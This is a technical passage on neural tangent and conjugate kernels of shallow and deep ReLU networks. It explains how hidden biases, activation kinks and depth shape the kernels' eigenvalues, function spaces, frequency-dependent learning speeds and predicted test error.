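Along any ray from the origin, the added function is a straight line. If three training inputs at distances 1, 2 and 3 along one ray have targets 0, 1 and 0, no such function fits them, and the kernel matrix is not invertible. In one dimension, the NTK is 2xx' + beta² for inputs of the same sign and 0 for inputs of opposite sign, so the added function is one straight line for positive x and another for negative x, usually with a jump between them.

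A real network is continuous, so in place of this jump it has a steep slope over a region that narrows as the network widens. In the kernel regime, its biases move by an amount of order 1/sqrt(m), and each unit's hyperplane shifts away from the origin by about as much. To fit the three points on a ray, the biases would have to move much further, and the NTK would not stay constant.

Random starting biases remove the restriction to straight lines along rays, because they place the units' hyperplanes at different distances from the origin. With beta = 1, the lifted versions of inputs at distances 1 and 2 along a ray are 18.4 degrees apart, so about 10% of the units switch somewhere between them. The restriction doesn't matter on the unit sphere, where every input has the same length. Holzmüller and Schölpple prove that on the sphere, the ReLU network's NTK has the same function space whether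 trained biases start at zero or at random, and the norms differ only by bounded factors. For the conjugate kernel, the biases have to start at random. St-Arnaud and colleagues add that with beta > 0, the NTK of a network with one hidden layer is positive definite on the sphere, so its kernel matrix is invertible for any set of distinct inputs. Without biases the matrix can be singular, because the shallow network cannot represent most odd frequencies.

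Biases do not make the kernel treat all locations alike. For one-dimensional inputs and random starting biases, the NTK is

2(xx' + beta²)(1 − ψ/π) + beta |x − x'| / π

Wang and Perdikaris (2026), in *Latent-MoE*, derive this expression without the factor 2 and study its consequences for networks that solve differential equations. At x = x' the kernel equals 2(x² + beta²). With their bias scale of 0.05, this is 0.005 at x = 0 and 2.005 at x = 1, about 400 times as large. If x is time, training data from late times can therefore strongly influence predictions at other times, even where the physics is different. To correct this, they divide the time axis among several subnetworks and give each one a time coordinate centred on its own interval. In their calculations of how far each training point's influence reaches, dividing and centring together removed the dependence on location, but dividing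 alone did not.

In one dimension, a unit switches at x = −beta b/w. This is a ratio of two normal variables and has a Cauchy distribution of scale beta, so half of the units switch within a distance beta of the origin. With beta = 0.05, only about 3% switch outside the interval from −1 to 1, so the network has very little flexibility there.

### Large bias scales

When beta is much larger than the inputs, the lifted inputs are long and nearly parallel. The angle between them is approximately their distance divided by their length, so ψ ≈ |x − x'| / beta. Substituting this into κ_0 = 1 − ψ/π gives

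k_0(z, z') ≈ 1 − |x − x'| / (π beta)

For degree 1, write κ_1 = cos ψ + (sin ψ − ψ cos ψ)/π. The cosine term, multiplied by the two lengths, is exactly x·x' + beta². The remainder is approximately ψ³/(3π), so

k_1(z, z') ≈ beta² + x·x' + |x − x'|³ / (3π beta)

The approximations are accurate at moderate scales. For two unit inputs 60 degrees apart and beta = 10, they give 0.9682 and 100.5106, compared with exact values of 0.9683 and 100.5106.

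The step kernel thus becomes a constant minus a multiple of the distance between the inputs, and the ReLU kernel becomes a constant plus the inner product plus a multiple of the distance cubed. The NTK combines them:

NTK ≈ 2 beta² − beta |x − x'| / π + 2 x·x'

The first term is the same for all pairs of inputs. It makes the constant part of the target very quick to learn, but it also makes the NTK matrix worse conditioned. For two unit inputs 60 degrees apart, the ratio of the matrix's larger eigenvalue to its smaller one is 2.8 without biases, 5.3 with random biases and beta = 1, and 96 with beta = 10. The larger eigenvalue limits the step size of gradient descent, so the difference between the two outputs takes many more steps to learn when beta is large, which is one reason to avoid a very large bias scale.

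Uniformly distributed biases make these expansions exact. Bach draws w uniformly from the unit sphere and b uniformly from the interval between −R and R, for inputs no longer than R. For a fixed w, a unit separates x from x' if its threshold lies between w·x and w·x', which has probability |w·(x − x')|/(2R). Averaging over the directions w leaves a multiple of |x − x'|, so the degree-0 kernel is a constant minus a multiple of the distance, with no approximation. In one dimension, with the factor 2 that this normalization requires, the kernels are

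degree 0: 1 − |x − x'| / (2R)

degree 1: R²/3 + xx' + |x − x'|³ / (12R)

The same distance terms appear in every dimension d, with constants that depend on d. Normal biases with a large beta give nearly the same result because the density of their switching points is almost flat near the origin.

### Splines in one dimension

With one-dimensional inputs, each ReLU unit is a straight line that bends at one point, so a network of m units is piecewise linear with at most m bends. Fitting a curve with the kernels that include biases is a spline method, meaning that it fits functions made of polynomial pieces, as statisticians have long done.

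If training adjusts only the output weights, starting from zero, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights. A bend at position t needs some total amount of output weight from the units that switch near t. If many units switch there, each needs only a small weight, so the sum of squares is small. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) shows that the resulting function minimises the integral of f''(t)² divided by the density of switching points, so curvature is penalised more where fewer units switch.

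With biases distributed uniformly over a range that covers the data, the density is constant, and the solution is a cubic spline. Bach gives the exact norms. For the degree-0 kernel above, the squared norm of f is

R × the integral of f'(t)² + (1/2) (f(R) + f(−R))²

For degree 1, the second derivative replaces the first, and the remaining terms depend only on the values and slopes of f at the ends of the interval.

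Normal weights and biases do not give an exact cubic spline, because the density of the switching points and the slopes of the units together make the penalty on f''(t)² proportional to (1 + t²/beta²)². Curvature is penalized 4 times as much at a distance beta from the origin as at the origin, and 100 times as much at 3 beta. When beta is large compared with the range of the data, the penalty is almost uniform over the data and the solution is close to a cubic spline.

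Training all the weights gives a less smooth function. Take three training points, at x = −1, 0 and 1, with targets 0, 1 and 0. A bias-free network cannot fit them, because its output at 0 is always 0. With random starting biases, the average predictions in the wide limit are as follows.

| Prediction at x = 0.5 | Only output weights train | All parameters train |
|---|---|---|
| beta = 1 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
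| beta very large | 0.69 | 0.50 |

In the limit of large beta, the conjugate kernel gives the natural cubic spline, a smooth curve with no curvature at its ends. The NTK joins the training points with straight lines, because its leading distance term is |x − x'| instead of |x − x'|³. At x = 2, outside the training data, the spline continues its downward slope to −1.5, while the NTK prediction stays at 0, the value at the nearest training point.

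Williams and colleagues tested the spline result by fitting 10 points from a square wave while training only the output weights. As the number of units grew, the fitted function converged to a cubic spline. They also observe that PyTorch draws the initial parameters of its linear layers from a uniform distribution by default, so uniform biases are common in practice. However, common software also trains the hidden layer by default, and the NTK is the relevant kernel for a network that trains all its parameters in the kernel regime.

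### Training only the biases

The biases contribute the term beta² k_0 to the NTK, and freezing all the weights isolates this term. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (November 2026), Chaudhari and Moura do this for a network with one hidden layer, output weights fixed at +1 or −1, and biases initialized as standard normal variables.

The derivative of the output with respect to a bias is zero if the unit is off, and a constant with a fixed sign if it is on. The input affects this derivative only through the list of units that are on, which Chaudhari and Moura call its activation code. In the scaling used here, the NTK is

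(2 beta²/m) × the number of units that are on at both x and x'

This formula is exact at every width and throughout training. Two inputs with the same code receive the same change in output, however far apart they are. While the codes stay fixed, training is ordinary linear regression with the codes as features, and it can fit any targets if the codes of the training inputs are linearly independent. When a bias crosses a threshold, a unit switches on or off at some input, and a new linear regression begins from the current parameters.

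As the width m grows, the fraction of units that are on at both inputs converges to (1 − ψ/π)/2, so the kernel converges to beta² k_0(z, z'). Chaudhari and Moura prove that over any fixed training time, the number of units that switch at a given training input grows no faster than sqrt(m). The fraction of units that switch and the change in the kernel therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/sqrt(m).

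They tested this on the target function sin(2x_1) + x_2²/2, using 30 training inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in five dimensions. They trained each network for 3,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent.

| Width | Units switched per training input | Fraction switched | Kernel change during training | Initial distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
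| 1,024 | 57 | 5.6% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| 4,096 | 117 | 2.9% | 0.77% | 1.8% |
| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | 0.28% | 0.79% |

The last two columns give the difference between two kernel matrices relative to the size of one of them. The kernel changed less than the proof allows, with a fitted rate of m^(−0.75) instead of m^(−0.5). Chaudhari and Moura explain that a unit that switches on or off at x affects the kernel at (x, x') only if it is on at x', and that switches in opposite directions can cancel.

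At every width, the random error in the initial kernel was larger than the kernel's change during training. Proofs for networks that train their hidden weights require far larger widths to control this change than to control the initial error. The measurements suggest that this difference in required width comes at least partly from the proof methods. However, they come from one small, smooth regression problem in which only the biases changed, and after 3,000 steps the narrowest network had not fitted the data as closely as the others.

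The kernel's stability also carried over to the predictions. The trained network's test predictions differed from those of the fixed-code regression by 17% of the total change the regression made at width 256, and by 1.5% at width 16,384.

### Conventions and output biases

Papers and software use the same words for different bias settings, so a formula from one source can give wrong numbers in another. The first thing to check is the initial bias value. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) start the biases at zero, which they describe as common in practice. They train only the hidden layer, scale the network by sqrt(1/m), and divide the lifted input (x, 1) by sqrt(2) to give it length 1. Their kernel is therefore (1/4)(x·x' + 1) k_0(x, x').

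The Neural Tangents software library, which Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Tangents*, introduced for computing infinite-width kernels, uses random biases. Each layer computes

σ_w W y / sqrt(n) + σ_b × (a vector of biases)

where y is the layer's input, n is the number of its entries, and the entries of W and the biases are standard normal. In the first layer n is the input dimension d, and the division by sqrt(d) changes the meaning of the bias scale. Taking σ_w / sqrt(d) out as a common factor gives

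beta = σ_b sqrt(d) / σ_w

For images with 784 pixels, setting σ_w = σ_b = 1 is equivalent to beta = 28. If each image has length 1, the biases dominate and the large-beta approximations apply. If pixel values are typically around 1 in size, each image has length about 28, and the weights and biases contribute equally. The bias-only experiment above uses the same division by sqrt(d), with σ_w² = 2, σ_b = 1 and d = 5, so beta = 1.58.

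A bias on the output is a separate choice. It adds a constant to f(x), so it adds a constant to the kernels. If the output bias has scale beta_out and starts as a standard normal variable, the conjugate kernel gains beta_out². If training changes it, the NTK gains beta_out², whatever its starting value. El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, combine the two kinds of start. Their hidden biases are standard normal, and their output bias starts at zero. With their scaling of sqrt(1/m), the NTK is

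(1/2) [ k_1(z, z') + (x·x' + 1) k_0(z, z') ] + 1, with z = (x, 1)

Lencevičius (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, uses a formula in which every layer, including the output, has a bias that starts at zero. For one hidden layer and beta = 1, this makes the NTK 2.609 at 60 degrees instead of 1.609, and 4 at 0 degrees. Lencevičius fits beta to the data, like the length scale of a Laplace kernel, and finds that it affects how closely the two kernels can match.

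With an output bias, the constant function c has squared norm at most c²/beta_out² under the kernel, so a large beta_out lets the network fit the average of the targets with very little norm. The output bias does not move the hyperplanes of the hidden units. A network with an output bias and no hidden biases can therefore have any value at the origin, but its graph along every ray from the origin is still a straight line.

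## Which functions the kernels can learn, with and without biases

A shallow ReLU network without hidden biases cannot represent cos 3φ, a wave with three peaks around a circle, however wide it is or however long it trains. Adding biases removes this restriction from the NTK, but removes it from the conjugate kernel only if the biases are initialized randomly. The reason is easiest to see for inputs on the unit sphere, where each kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs.

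### Frequencies on the sphere

In two dimensions the unit sphere is a circle, and a function on it is a sum of waves cos(lφ) and sin(lφ) with frequencies l = 0, 1, 2, .... In higher dimensions, spherical harmonics replace the waves. They are polynomials in the coordinates of x, and their degree l serves as the frequency. The harmonics of frequency 0 are the constants, and those of frequency 1 are the linear functions w·x. The number of independent harmonics of frequency l grows like l^(d−2). In ten dimensions there are 10 of frequency 1, 54 of frequency 2 and 660 of frequency 4.

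Every kernel that depends only on the angle has the spherical harmonics as its eigenfunctions. If Y is a harmonic of frequency l and x' is uniform on the sphere, then

the average over x' of k(x, x') Y(x') = μ_l Y(x)

The eigenvalue μ_l depends on the kernel and is the same for every harmonic of frequency l. If a function has coefficients c_1, c_2, … in an orthonormal basis of harmonics, its squared norm under the kernel is the sum of c_i² / μ_l, where l is the frequency of harmonic i. A coefficient of a given size therefore adds more to the norm when its frequency has a smaller eigenvalue, and the function space excludes any function with a component at a frequency whose eigenvalue is zero.

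On the circle, the eigenvalues for l ≥ 2 have short formulas:

conjugate kernel, no biases: 4 / (π²(l² − 1)²) for even l, 0 for odd l

NTK, no biases: 2(l² + 3) / (π²(l² − 1)²) for even l, 0 for odd l

NTK, biases that start at zero: the same for even l, 2 beta² / (π² l²) for odd l

Basri and colleagues derived the corresponding formulas for training the hidden layer alone. The table gives the values with beta = 1.

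| Frequency | Conjugate kernel, no biases | NTK, no biases | NTK, biases start at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 0.608 | 1.108 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.0450 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0.0018 | 0.0171 | 0.0171 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0081 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 |

### Why a bias-free network misses most odd frequencies

The ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an even one, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. Substituting this into the bias-free network gives

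f(x) = sqrt(1/(2m)) × [ the sum over j of a_j w_j·x + the sum over j of a_j |w_j·x| ]

Since max(u, 0) = (u + |u|)/2, a ReLU network without biases is half the sum of the terms a_j w_j·x plus half the sum of the terms a_j |w_j·x|. The first sum is linear in x, so it has frequency 1. The second is the same at x and −x, whereas harmonics of odd frequency change sign, so it contains only even frequencies. The network therefore contains no odd frequencies above 1.

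The argument holds for any weights, so it applies at every width, before, during and after training, for any loss, and both inside and outside the kernel regime. Every random network lacks these frequencies, so the conjugate kernel does too. The NTK also lacks them, because its features are derivatives of the network with respect to its weights, and taking these derivatives cannot introduce a frequency that is absent for all weights.

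A shallow ReLU network without biases cannot fit six training points at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees on the unit circle if their targets alternate between 1 and −1, the values of cos 3φ. For any such network, (f(x) − f(−x))/2 is a linear function of x. The targets require this function to be 1 at 0 degrees, −1 at 60 degrees and 1 at 120 degrees. But the unit vector at 60 degrees is the sum of the unit vectors at 0 and 120 degrees, so a linear function that is 1 at both of those must be 2 at 60 degrees. The least-squares solution is 0 at all six points, so training can do no better than a network that always outputs 0.

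With an odd number of evenly spaced points, no two points are opposite, so a fit exists, but it interpolates badly. At 51 such points, cos 3φ and cos 48φ have identical values, and the network can represent frequency 48. Basri and colleagues fitted a bias-free network with 2,000 hidden units to 51 points from cos 3φ. It passed through every point but was far off between them, while a network trained on cos 4φ interpolated well.

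The restriction matters only if the data contain opposite or nearly opposite inputs. Images with nonnegative pixel values have no opposite pairs, so any function on them extends to an even function on the whole sphere, and parity alone does not exclude it.

### Which biases restore the odd frequencies

Biases that start at zero do not change the conjugate kernel, so they do not expand the set of functions it can learn. They add the term beta² k_0 to the NTK. This term comes from step functions, and a step function equals 1/2 plus half the sign of its argument. The constant gives the term frequency 0, and the sign, which is odd, gives it all the odd frequencies, including those missing from the weights' contribution.

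| Odd frequencies from 3 upwards | No biases | Biases start at zero | Biases start at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate kernel | missing | missing | present |
| NTK | missing | present | present |

Holzmüller and Schölpple prove all six entries as special cases of a theorem that covers many activations.

How much biases initialized at zero help depends on the bias scale beta, because their contribution is proportional to beta². At beta = 0.1, the eigenvalue for frequency 3 on the circle is 0.000225, about the same as for frequency 30, so cos 3φ is about as hard to learn as cos 30φ.

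With random initial biases, the network still has a linear odd part as a function of the lifted input (x, beta). But every lifted input has the same positive last coordinate, so no two are opposite, and the parity restriction excludes no functions. When beta is small, some lifted inputs are nearly opposite, and the low odd frequencies still have reduced eigenvalues. On the circle, this difference between odd and even frequencies shrinks roughly like e^(−2 beta l) as the frequency l grows.

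### How the shape of the kernel sets the decay

At high frequencies the eigenvalues depend only on how the kernel behaves near 0 and 180 degrees. On the circle, integration by parts shows this directly. Write K(θ) for the kernel as a function of the angle, and K' and K'' for its derivatives. Then for l ≥ 1

μ_l = (1/π) × the integral of K(θ) cos(lθ) from 0 to π

= [ (−1)^l K'(π) − K'(0) ] / (π l²) − (1/(π l²)) × the integral of K''(θ) cos(lθ)

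The remaining integral shrinks as l grows, so the slopes at the two ends determine the leading term. With biases initialized at zero, the NTK has slope −(1 + beta²)/π at angle 0 and (1 − beta²)/π at 180 degrees. The bracket therefore equals 2/π for even l and 2 beta²/π for odd l, which agrees with the formulas above. The conjugate kernel has zero slope at both ends, so its 1/l² term vanishes. Integrating by parts twice more brings in its nonzero third derivative and gives eigenvalues of order 1/l⁴.

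Bietti and Bach proved the general rule. A kernel that is smooth in between may contain a term c θ^p near angle 0 and a term e (π − θ)^p near 180 degrees, where p is the smallest power that is not an even whole number. Its eigenvalues then behave like

μ_l ≈ C × [ c + (−1)^l e ] × l^(−(d − 1 + p))

where C depends only on d and p. The NTK has a corner at angle 0, so p = 1 and its eigenvalues decay like l^(−d). The conjugate kernel, κ_1 ≈ 1 − θ²/2 + θ³/(3π), has p = 3, and its eigenvalues decay like l^(−(d+2)). In ten dimensions, doubling the frequency divides the NTK's eigenvalue by about 1,000 and the conjugate kernel's by about 4,000. The extra factor l^(−(d−2)) compared with the circle reflects the number of harmonics, since about l^(d−2) of them share what a single frequency contributes to the kernel.

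The rule can also be used to check claims about other architectures. *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Choraria, Dadi and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the outputs of two ReLU layers unit by unit and states that the eigenvalues then decay no faster than l^(−(d+3)/2). This cannot be true for d ≥ 5, because the sum over all frequencies of each eigenvalue times its number of harmonics must equal the kernel's value at identical inputs, and at that rate the sum would be infinite. The kernel has an ordinary corner at angle 0 and none at 180 degrees, so its eigenvalues decay like l^(−d) at both odd and even frequencies. The multiplication therefore restores the odd frequencies without changing the rate, and any speed-up at other high frequencies must come from the constants or from effects outside the kernel regime.

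All these rates describe frequencies well above d. For images with 784 pixels, there are 307,719 harmonics of frequency 2 alone, more than most datasets have examples, so raw high-dimensional data rarely show the asymptotic decay directly.

### Smoothness, and the match with the Laplace kernel

The decay rate translates into a statement about derivatives. If the eigenvalues decay like l^(−2s), the squared norm is, up to constant factors, the sum of l^(2s) c_i² over the harmonics. This is the norm of the Sobolev space of order s. For a whole number s, that space contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s have a finite mean square, and fractional orders fill the gaps. With random starting biases, the function spaces on the sphere are therefore

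NTK: Sobolev space of order d/2

conjugate kernel: Sobolev space of order d/2 + 1

A function on the circle must have one derivative for the NTK and two for the conjugate kernel. In ten dimensions, a function must have five and six, respectively. Without biases, the same requirements apply to the even part of the function, and the odd part must be linear.

The NTK's larger space lets it approximate rough functions with a smaller norm. Bietti and Mairal bound the error of the best approximation with a given norm, for target functions that are even and whose slope never exceeds some limit (a Lipschitz condition). Ignoring logarithms, halving this bound in ten dimensions takes 16 times the norm with the NTK and 32 times with the conjugate kernel. However, functions of norm 1 under the NTK can be arbitrarily steep over short distances.

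Both kernels' function spaces are small in high dimensions. A single ReLU unit, ReLU(w·x), is outside the NTK's space as soon as d ≥ 3. Its squared coefficients at frequency l add up to order l^(−4), and the norm multiplies them by l^d, so the sum over l is infinite. Finite-width networks are sums of such units, and Bietti and Mairal point out that they are also outside the space, even though the limit of their training is in it. The random starting function is outside the space too. Holzmüller and Schölpple show that for inputs in two or three dimensions its smoothness is just below order 3/2, and in three dimensions the NTK's space requires order 3/2.

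The Laplace kernel exp(−c|x − x'|) has the same kind of peak as the NTK. On the sphere, |x − x'| = 2 sin(θ/2), so the kernel is approximately 1 − cθ near angle 0, and it has no corner at 180 degrees. Its eigenvalues decay like l^(−d) at all frequencies l. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* uses this decay to prove that the Laplace kernel and the NTK of a shallow network with biases initialized at zero have the same function space on the sphere.

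The paper also proved that the spaces of deeper networks contain this one and conjectured that they contain nothing more. Chen and Xu (2020) proved the conjecture in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*. They expand each kernel in powers of u = cos θ. All the coefficients are nonnegative, and those of both kernels are at most of order n^(−3/2) at power n. Some multiple of the Laplace kernel has larger coefficients than the NTK at every power, so the difference between the two is itself a kernel. This implies that the Laplace kernel's space contains the NTK's.

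The kernels have the same space, but their norms agree only up to constant factors, so regression on the same data gives different functions. Chen and Xu show that the space of exp(−|x − x'|^γ/σ) grows as γ gets smaller and is larger than the NTK's for γ < 1, so the NTK is not the roughest of the common kernels. The Gaussian kernel, with γ = 2, has eigenvalues that decay faster than any power of l, and its space contains only infinitely smooth functions.

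### Depth changes the constants

A second hidden layer restores the odd frequencies without any biases. In that layer, the z in ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 is a sum of first-layer outputs, so it combines a linear function of x with an even one. The absolute value of such a combination has both odd and even parts. The effect appears in the kernel through the angle between features. Opposite inputs have first-layer features at 90 degrees to each other, so they are no longer opposite when they reach the second layer.

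At high frequencies, by Bietti and Bach's rule, the odd eigenvalues of a bias-free NTK are proportional to the difference between the strengths of the kernel's corners at 0 and 180 degrees, and the even eigenvalues are proportional to the sum. With h hidden layers, the corner at 0 degrees has strength h(h + 1)/2, in units where the shallow network's is 1. The corner at 180 degrees has strength 1, 1/2 and 0.30 for one, two and three layers. The ratio of odd to even eigenvalues at high frequencies is therefore 0 for one hidden layer, 2.5/3.5 = 0.71 for two and 0.90 for three.

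Further layers change only the constants, because applying κ_1 again does not change the smallest odd power in the kernel's expansion around angle 0. The coefficient of that term grows roughly with the square of the depth, so a deeper network has a sharper peak and corresponds to a Laplace kernel with a larger c. The function space is the same for all networks with at least two hidden layers, or at least one if the network has biases.

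Bietti and Bach compared depths by kernel ridge regression on 50,000 MNIST digits. Test accuracy for the NTK was 98.49% with one hidden layer, 98.53% with two and 98.46% with four. The conjugate kernel was slightly better at every depth, at 98.60% to 98.67%, and they attribute this to the smoothness of the task. They conclude that the kernel regime cannot explain why depth helps fully connected networks in practice. This conclusion does not extend to convolutional networks, whose kernels depend on more than the angle between two inputs.

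Step activations are the exception, since each additional hidden layer enlarges the conjugate kernel's space. With h hidden layers, the space has order (d − 1)/2 + 2^(−h), which decreases toward (d − 1)/2, the lower limit for a kernel of this type. But step units have zero gradient with respect to the inner weights, so gradient descent cannot train the hidden layers.

### The kink of the activation sets the smoothness

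Holzmüller and Schölpple extend the theory to activations that are smooth everywhere except at zero. Let s be the order of the lowest derivative that jumps there. For the ReLU, s = 1, because the function is continuous but its slope jumps from 0 to 1. If the biases are initialized randomly and s ≥ 1 is finite, the function spaces on the sphere have order d/2 + s − 1 for the NTK and d/2 + s for the conjugate kernel, at every depth.

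| Activation | s | NTK | Conjugate kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, SELU | 1 | d/2 | d/2 + 1 |
| ELU (standard form) | 2 | d/2 + 1 | d/2 + 2 |
| max(0, z)^q, q ≥ 1 | q | d/2 + q − 1 | d/2 + q |
| GELU, tanh | none | inside every Sobolev space | inside every Sobolev space |

The ELU returns z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z. Its slope is 1 on both sides of zero, but its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0. The SELU scales the two halves by different constants, so its slope jumps. Because of this kink, its kernels have the same function spaces as the ReLU's, even though one half is curved. The GELU and tanh have no kink, and their kernels' eigenvalues decay faster than any power of l. With biases, their function spaces still contain every polynomial, so the kernels can approximate any continuous function, but rough functions have a very large norm. A polynomial activation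 is the extreme case, because its function space contains only polynomials up to a fixed degree.

The parity restriction follows from the same analysis. In a shallow network without biases, a jump in an odd-numbered derivative affects the even frequencies, and a jump in an even-numbered derivative affects the odd ones. The ReLU's only jump is in its first derivative. The SELU's second derivative also jumps, so its bias-free NTK has odd frequencies too, with eigenvalues that decay like l^(−(d+2)), compared with l^(−d) for the even ones. The standard ELU has the opposite pattern, and its eigenvalues for even frequencies decay faster, like l^(−(d+4)). Smooth activations can also have the parity restriction. The GELU satisfies GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, so its odd part is linear, like the ReLU's, and a bias-free shallow GELU network misses the same frequencies.

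This choice affected results in a physics application. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) train small networks to satisfy a symmetry equation that has infinitely many solutions, given one known value of the function and its behaviour at one end. The networks recovered the physically correct function to within a few percent, apparently because training favours the smoothest solutions. Tanh and GELU networks did this well, while ReLU networks gave less smooth functions and worse results.

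### How fast each frequency is learned

The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix set the speed of training in the kernel regime. With n training inputs spread evenly over the sphere, these eigenvalues are close to n μ_l, so the time to learn frequency l is proportional to 1/μ_l. This time grows like l^d for the NTK with biases, and training only the output layer is slower by a factor of l². For the Gaussian kernel, the time grows exponentially with l.

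Basri and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on a single harmonic and counting the passes through the data until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. Their shallow networks had 4,000 hidden units for the circle and 16,000 for the sphere in three dimensions. Their deep networks had 256 units per layer, and their inputs lay on a circle or sphere randomly rotated within a 30-dimensional space. The table gives the fitted exponent for the growth of training time with l.

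| Network | Circle (predicted 2) | Sphere in three dimensions (predicted 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, no biases, even frequencies | 2.15 | 2.74 |
| Shallow, with biases | 1.94 | 2.87 |
| Five hidden layers, with biases | 1.94 | – |
| Residual network, ten hidden layers, with biases | 2.11 | 3.13 |

The measured powers are close to the predicted ones even for the deep networks, which are far narrower than the theory assumes. The exponent matched the dimension of the circle or sphere containing the data, not the 30 dimensions of the input, so data near a low-dimensional surface may be much easier to learn than l^d suggests when d is the raw input dimension. The experiments used clean targets with one frequency each, and the fits cover a modest range of frequencies.

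Without biases, the error for odd frequencies from 3 upwards barely changed before Basri and colleagues stopped training, after 1,800 steps on the circle and 40,000 on the sphere. The kernel explains why the networks could not fit even the training points. If the 1,001 points on the circle are evenly spaced, cos 3φ equals cos 998φ at every point. A fit therefore exists, because 998 is even, but learning it in the kernel regime takes about 30,000 times as long as learning cos 4φ.

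*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) bounded the speed of learning a one-dimensional wave of frequency l by a multiple of 1/l, without using the NTK. The kernel calculation gives the sharper rate 1/l². Basri and colleagues also trained a deep network with a cross-entropy loss to classify points by the sign of a wave, and found an exponent of 2.34 instead of 2, so lower frequencies are learned faster even without a squared-error loss.

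When the training data are unevenly distributed, a network learns faster where they are denser. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, a 2020 follow-up by the same group, found that the time to learn a frequency l near a point x grows like l^d divided by the density of the data at x. A network can therefore have learned the fine detail of a function where examples are plentiful while it still fits only the broad shape elsewhere.

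### Inputs off the sphere

*On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* shows that when the data density depends only on |x|, the eigenfunctions of the bias-free NTK are |x| Y(x/|x|), where Y is a spherical harmonic. With biases initialized at zero, the eigenfunctions have the form (a|x| + b) Y(x/|x|).

For a shallow network, the parity restriction partly returns. The weights contribute terms that grow with |x| and contain only even frequencies and frequency 1. The biases contribute terms that do not depend on |x| and contain only odd frequencies and frequency 0. In the plane, the NTK with biases initialized at zero can therefore represent cos 3φ but not |x| cos 3φ, and |x| cos 2φ but not cos 2φ. On the unit circle, where |x| = 1, the two functions in each pair are equal, so the kernel can represent both.

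Random initial biases remove this restriction too. The lifted inputs, rescaled to length 1, cover part of one half of a sphere in d + 1 dimensions. The results for the sphere apply with d + 1 in place of d, and parity excludes no functions on a half-sphere. On a bounded region of ordinary space, the NTK's function space is the Sobolev space of order (d + 1)/2, and the conjugate kernel's is the Sobolev space of order (d + 3)/2. In one dimension these orders are 1 and 2, which matches the straight-line and cubic-spline interpolation found for a large bias scale. The Laplace kernel also has order (d + 1)/2 on such a region, so it has the same function space as the NTK, as it does on the sphere. The norms differ more than on the sphere, because the NTK, unlike the Laplace kernel, depends on the distance from the origin.

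These differences seem to matter little on real data. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* compares kernels on 90 datasets with fewer than 5,000 examples each. The NTK averaged 81.95% accuracy, the Laplace kernel 81.12%, and a version of the Laplace kernel that scales with the input lengths, as the bias-free NTK does, 81.74%. A similarly scaled exp(−c|x − x'|^γ) with a tuned γ did best, at 82.25%. The scaled Gaussian kernel has a far smaller function space but still reached 81.46%. The NTK and the Laplace kernel therefore perform similarly on these datasets, but this is weak evidence that their shared function space is the reason, since kernels with very different function spaces perform almost equally well on datasets of this size.

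## The test error of the infinitely wide network

In the kernel regime, the trained network predicts by kernel regression. Its test error therefore depends on the kernel, the target function, the label noise and the training inputs. For random inputs, a short formula in the kernel's eigenvalues approximates the average error well.

### The eigenvalue formula

List the kernel's eigenvalues one at a time as λ_1, λ_2, …, so that μ_l appears once for every harmonic of frequency l. Let v_i be the target's coefficient on the i-th eigenfunction, and let the labels contain independent noise of variance σ². For n random training inputs, find the positive number c that solves

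sum over i of λ_i / (λ_i + c) + ridge / c = n

The learned share of component i is s_i = λ_i / (λ_i + c). Averaged over training sets, the regression returns the coefficient s_i v_i instead of v_i. The average squared error on new labels with the same noise is

test error = n / (n − sum of s_i²) × [ sum of (1 − s_i)² v_i² + σ² ]

As n grows, c falls, and the regression learns component i once c is well below λ_i. The bracket contains the part of the target that the average prediction misses, plus the noise. The factor in front is above 1 because predictions vary with the training set.

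Training a network to convergence from an initial output of zero corresponds to a ridge parameter of zero. If the network instead starts from a random function f_0, it has to learn the target minus f_0, which adds the conjugate kernel's i-th eigenvalue to v_i² on average.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the formula in two ways, by tracking the effect of one extra training example and by using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found a simpler derivation that starts from an exact law. Without a ridge, the learned shares of a complete set of orthonormal functions add up to exactly n, for any kernel and any training set with an invertible kernel matrix. Each example therefore adds one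 to the total, and the kernel determines only how the total is divided among the possible targets.

The rest of the derivation treats the kernel's features as independent Gaussian variables, so it is not a theorem, but experiments support it well. Bordelon and colleagues found close agreement for shallow ReLU networks of width 10,000 on 30-dimensional inputs, and Simon and colleagues found it for networks with four hidden layers of width 500. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) applies the theory to the shallow network's NTK on handwritten digits. The kernel has nearly the same eigenvalues on images of 0s and 1s as on images of 8s and 9s, but kernel regression needs fewer examples to separate 0s from 1s because that target has more of its weight on the leading eigenfunctions.

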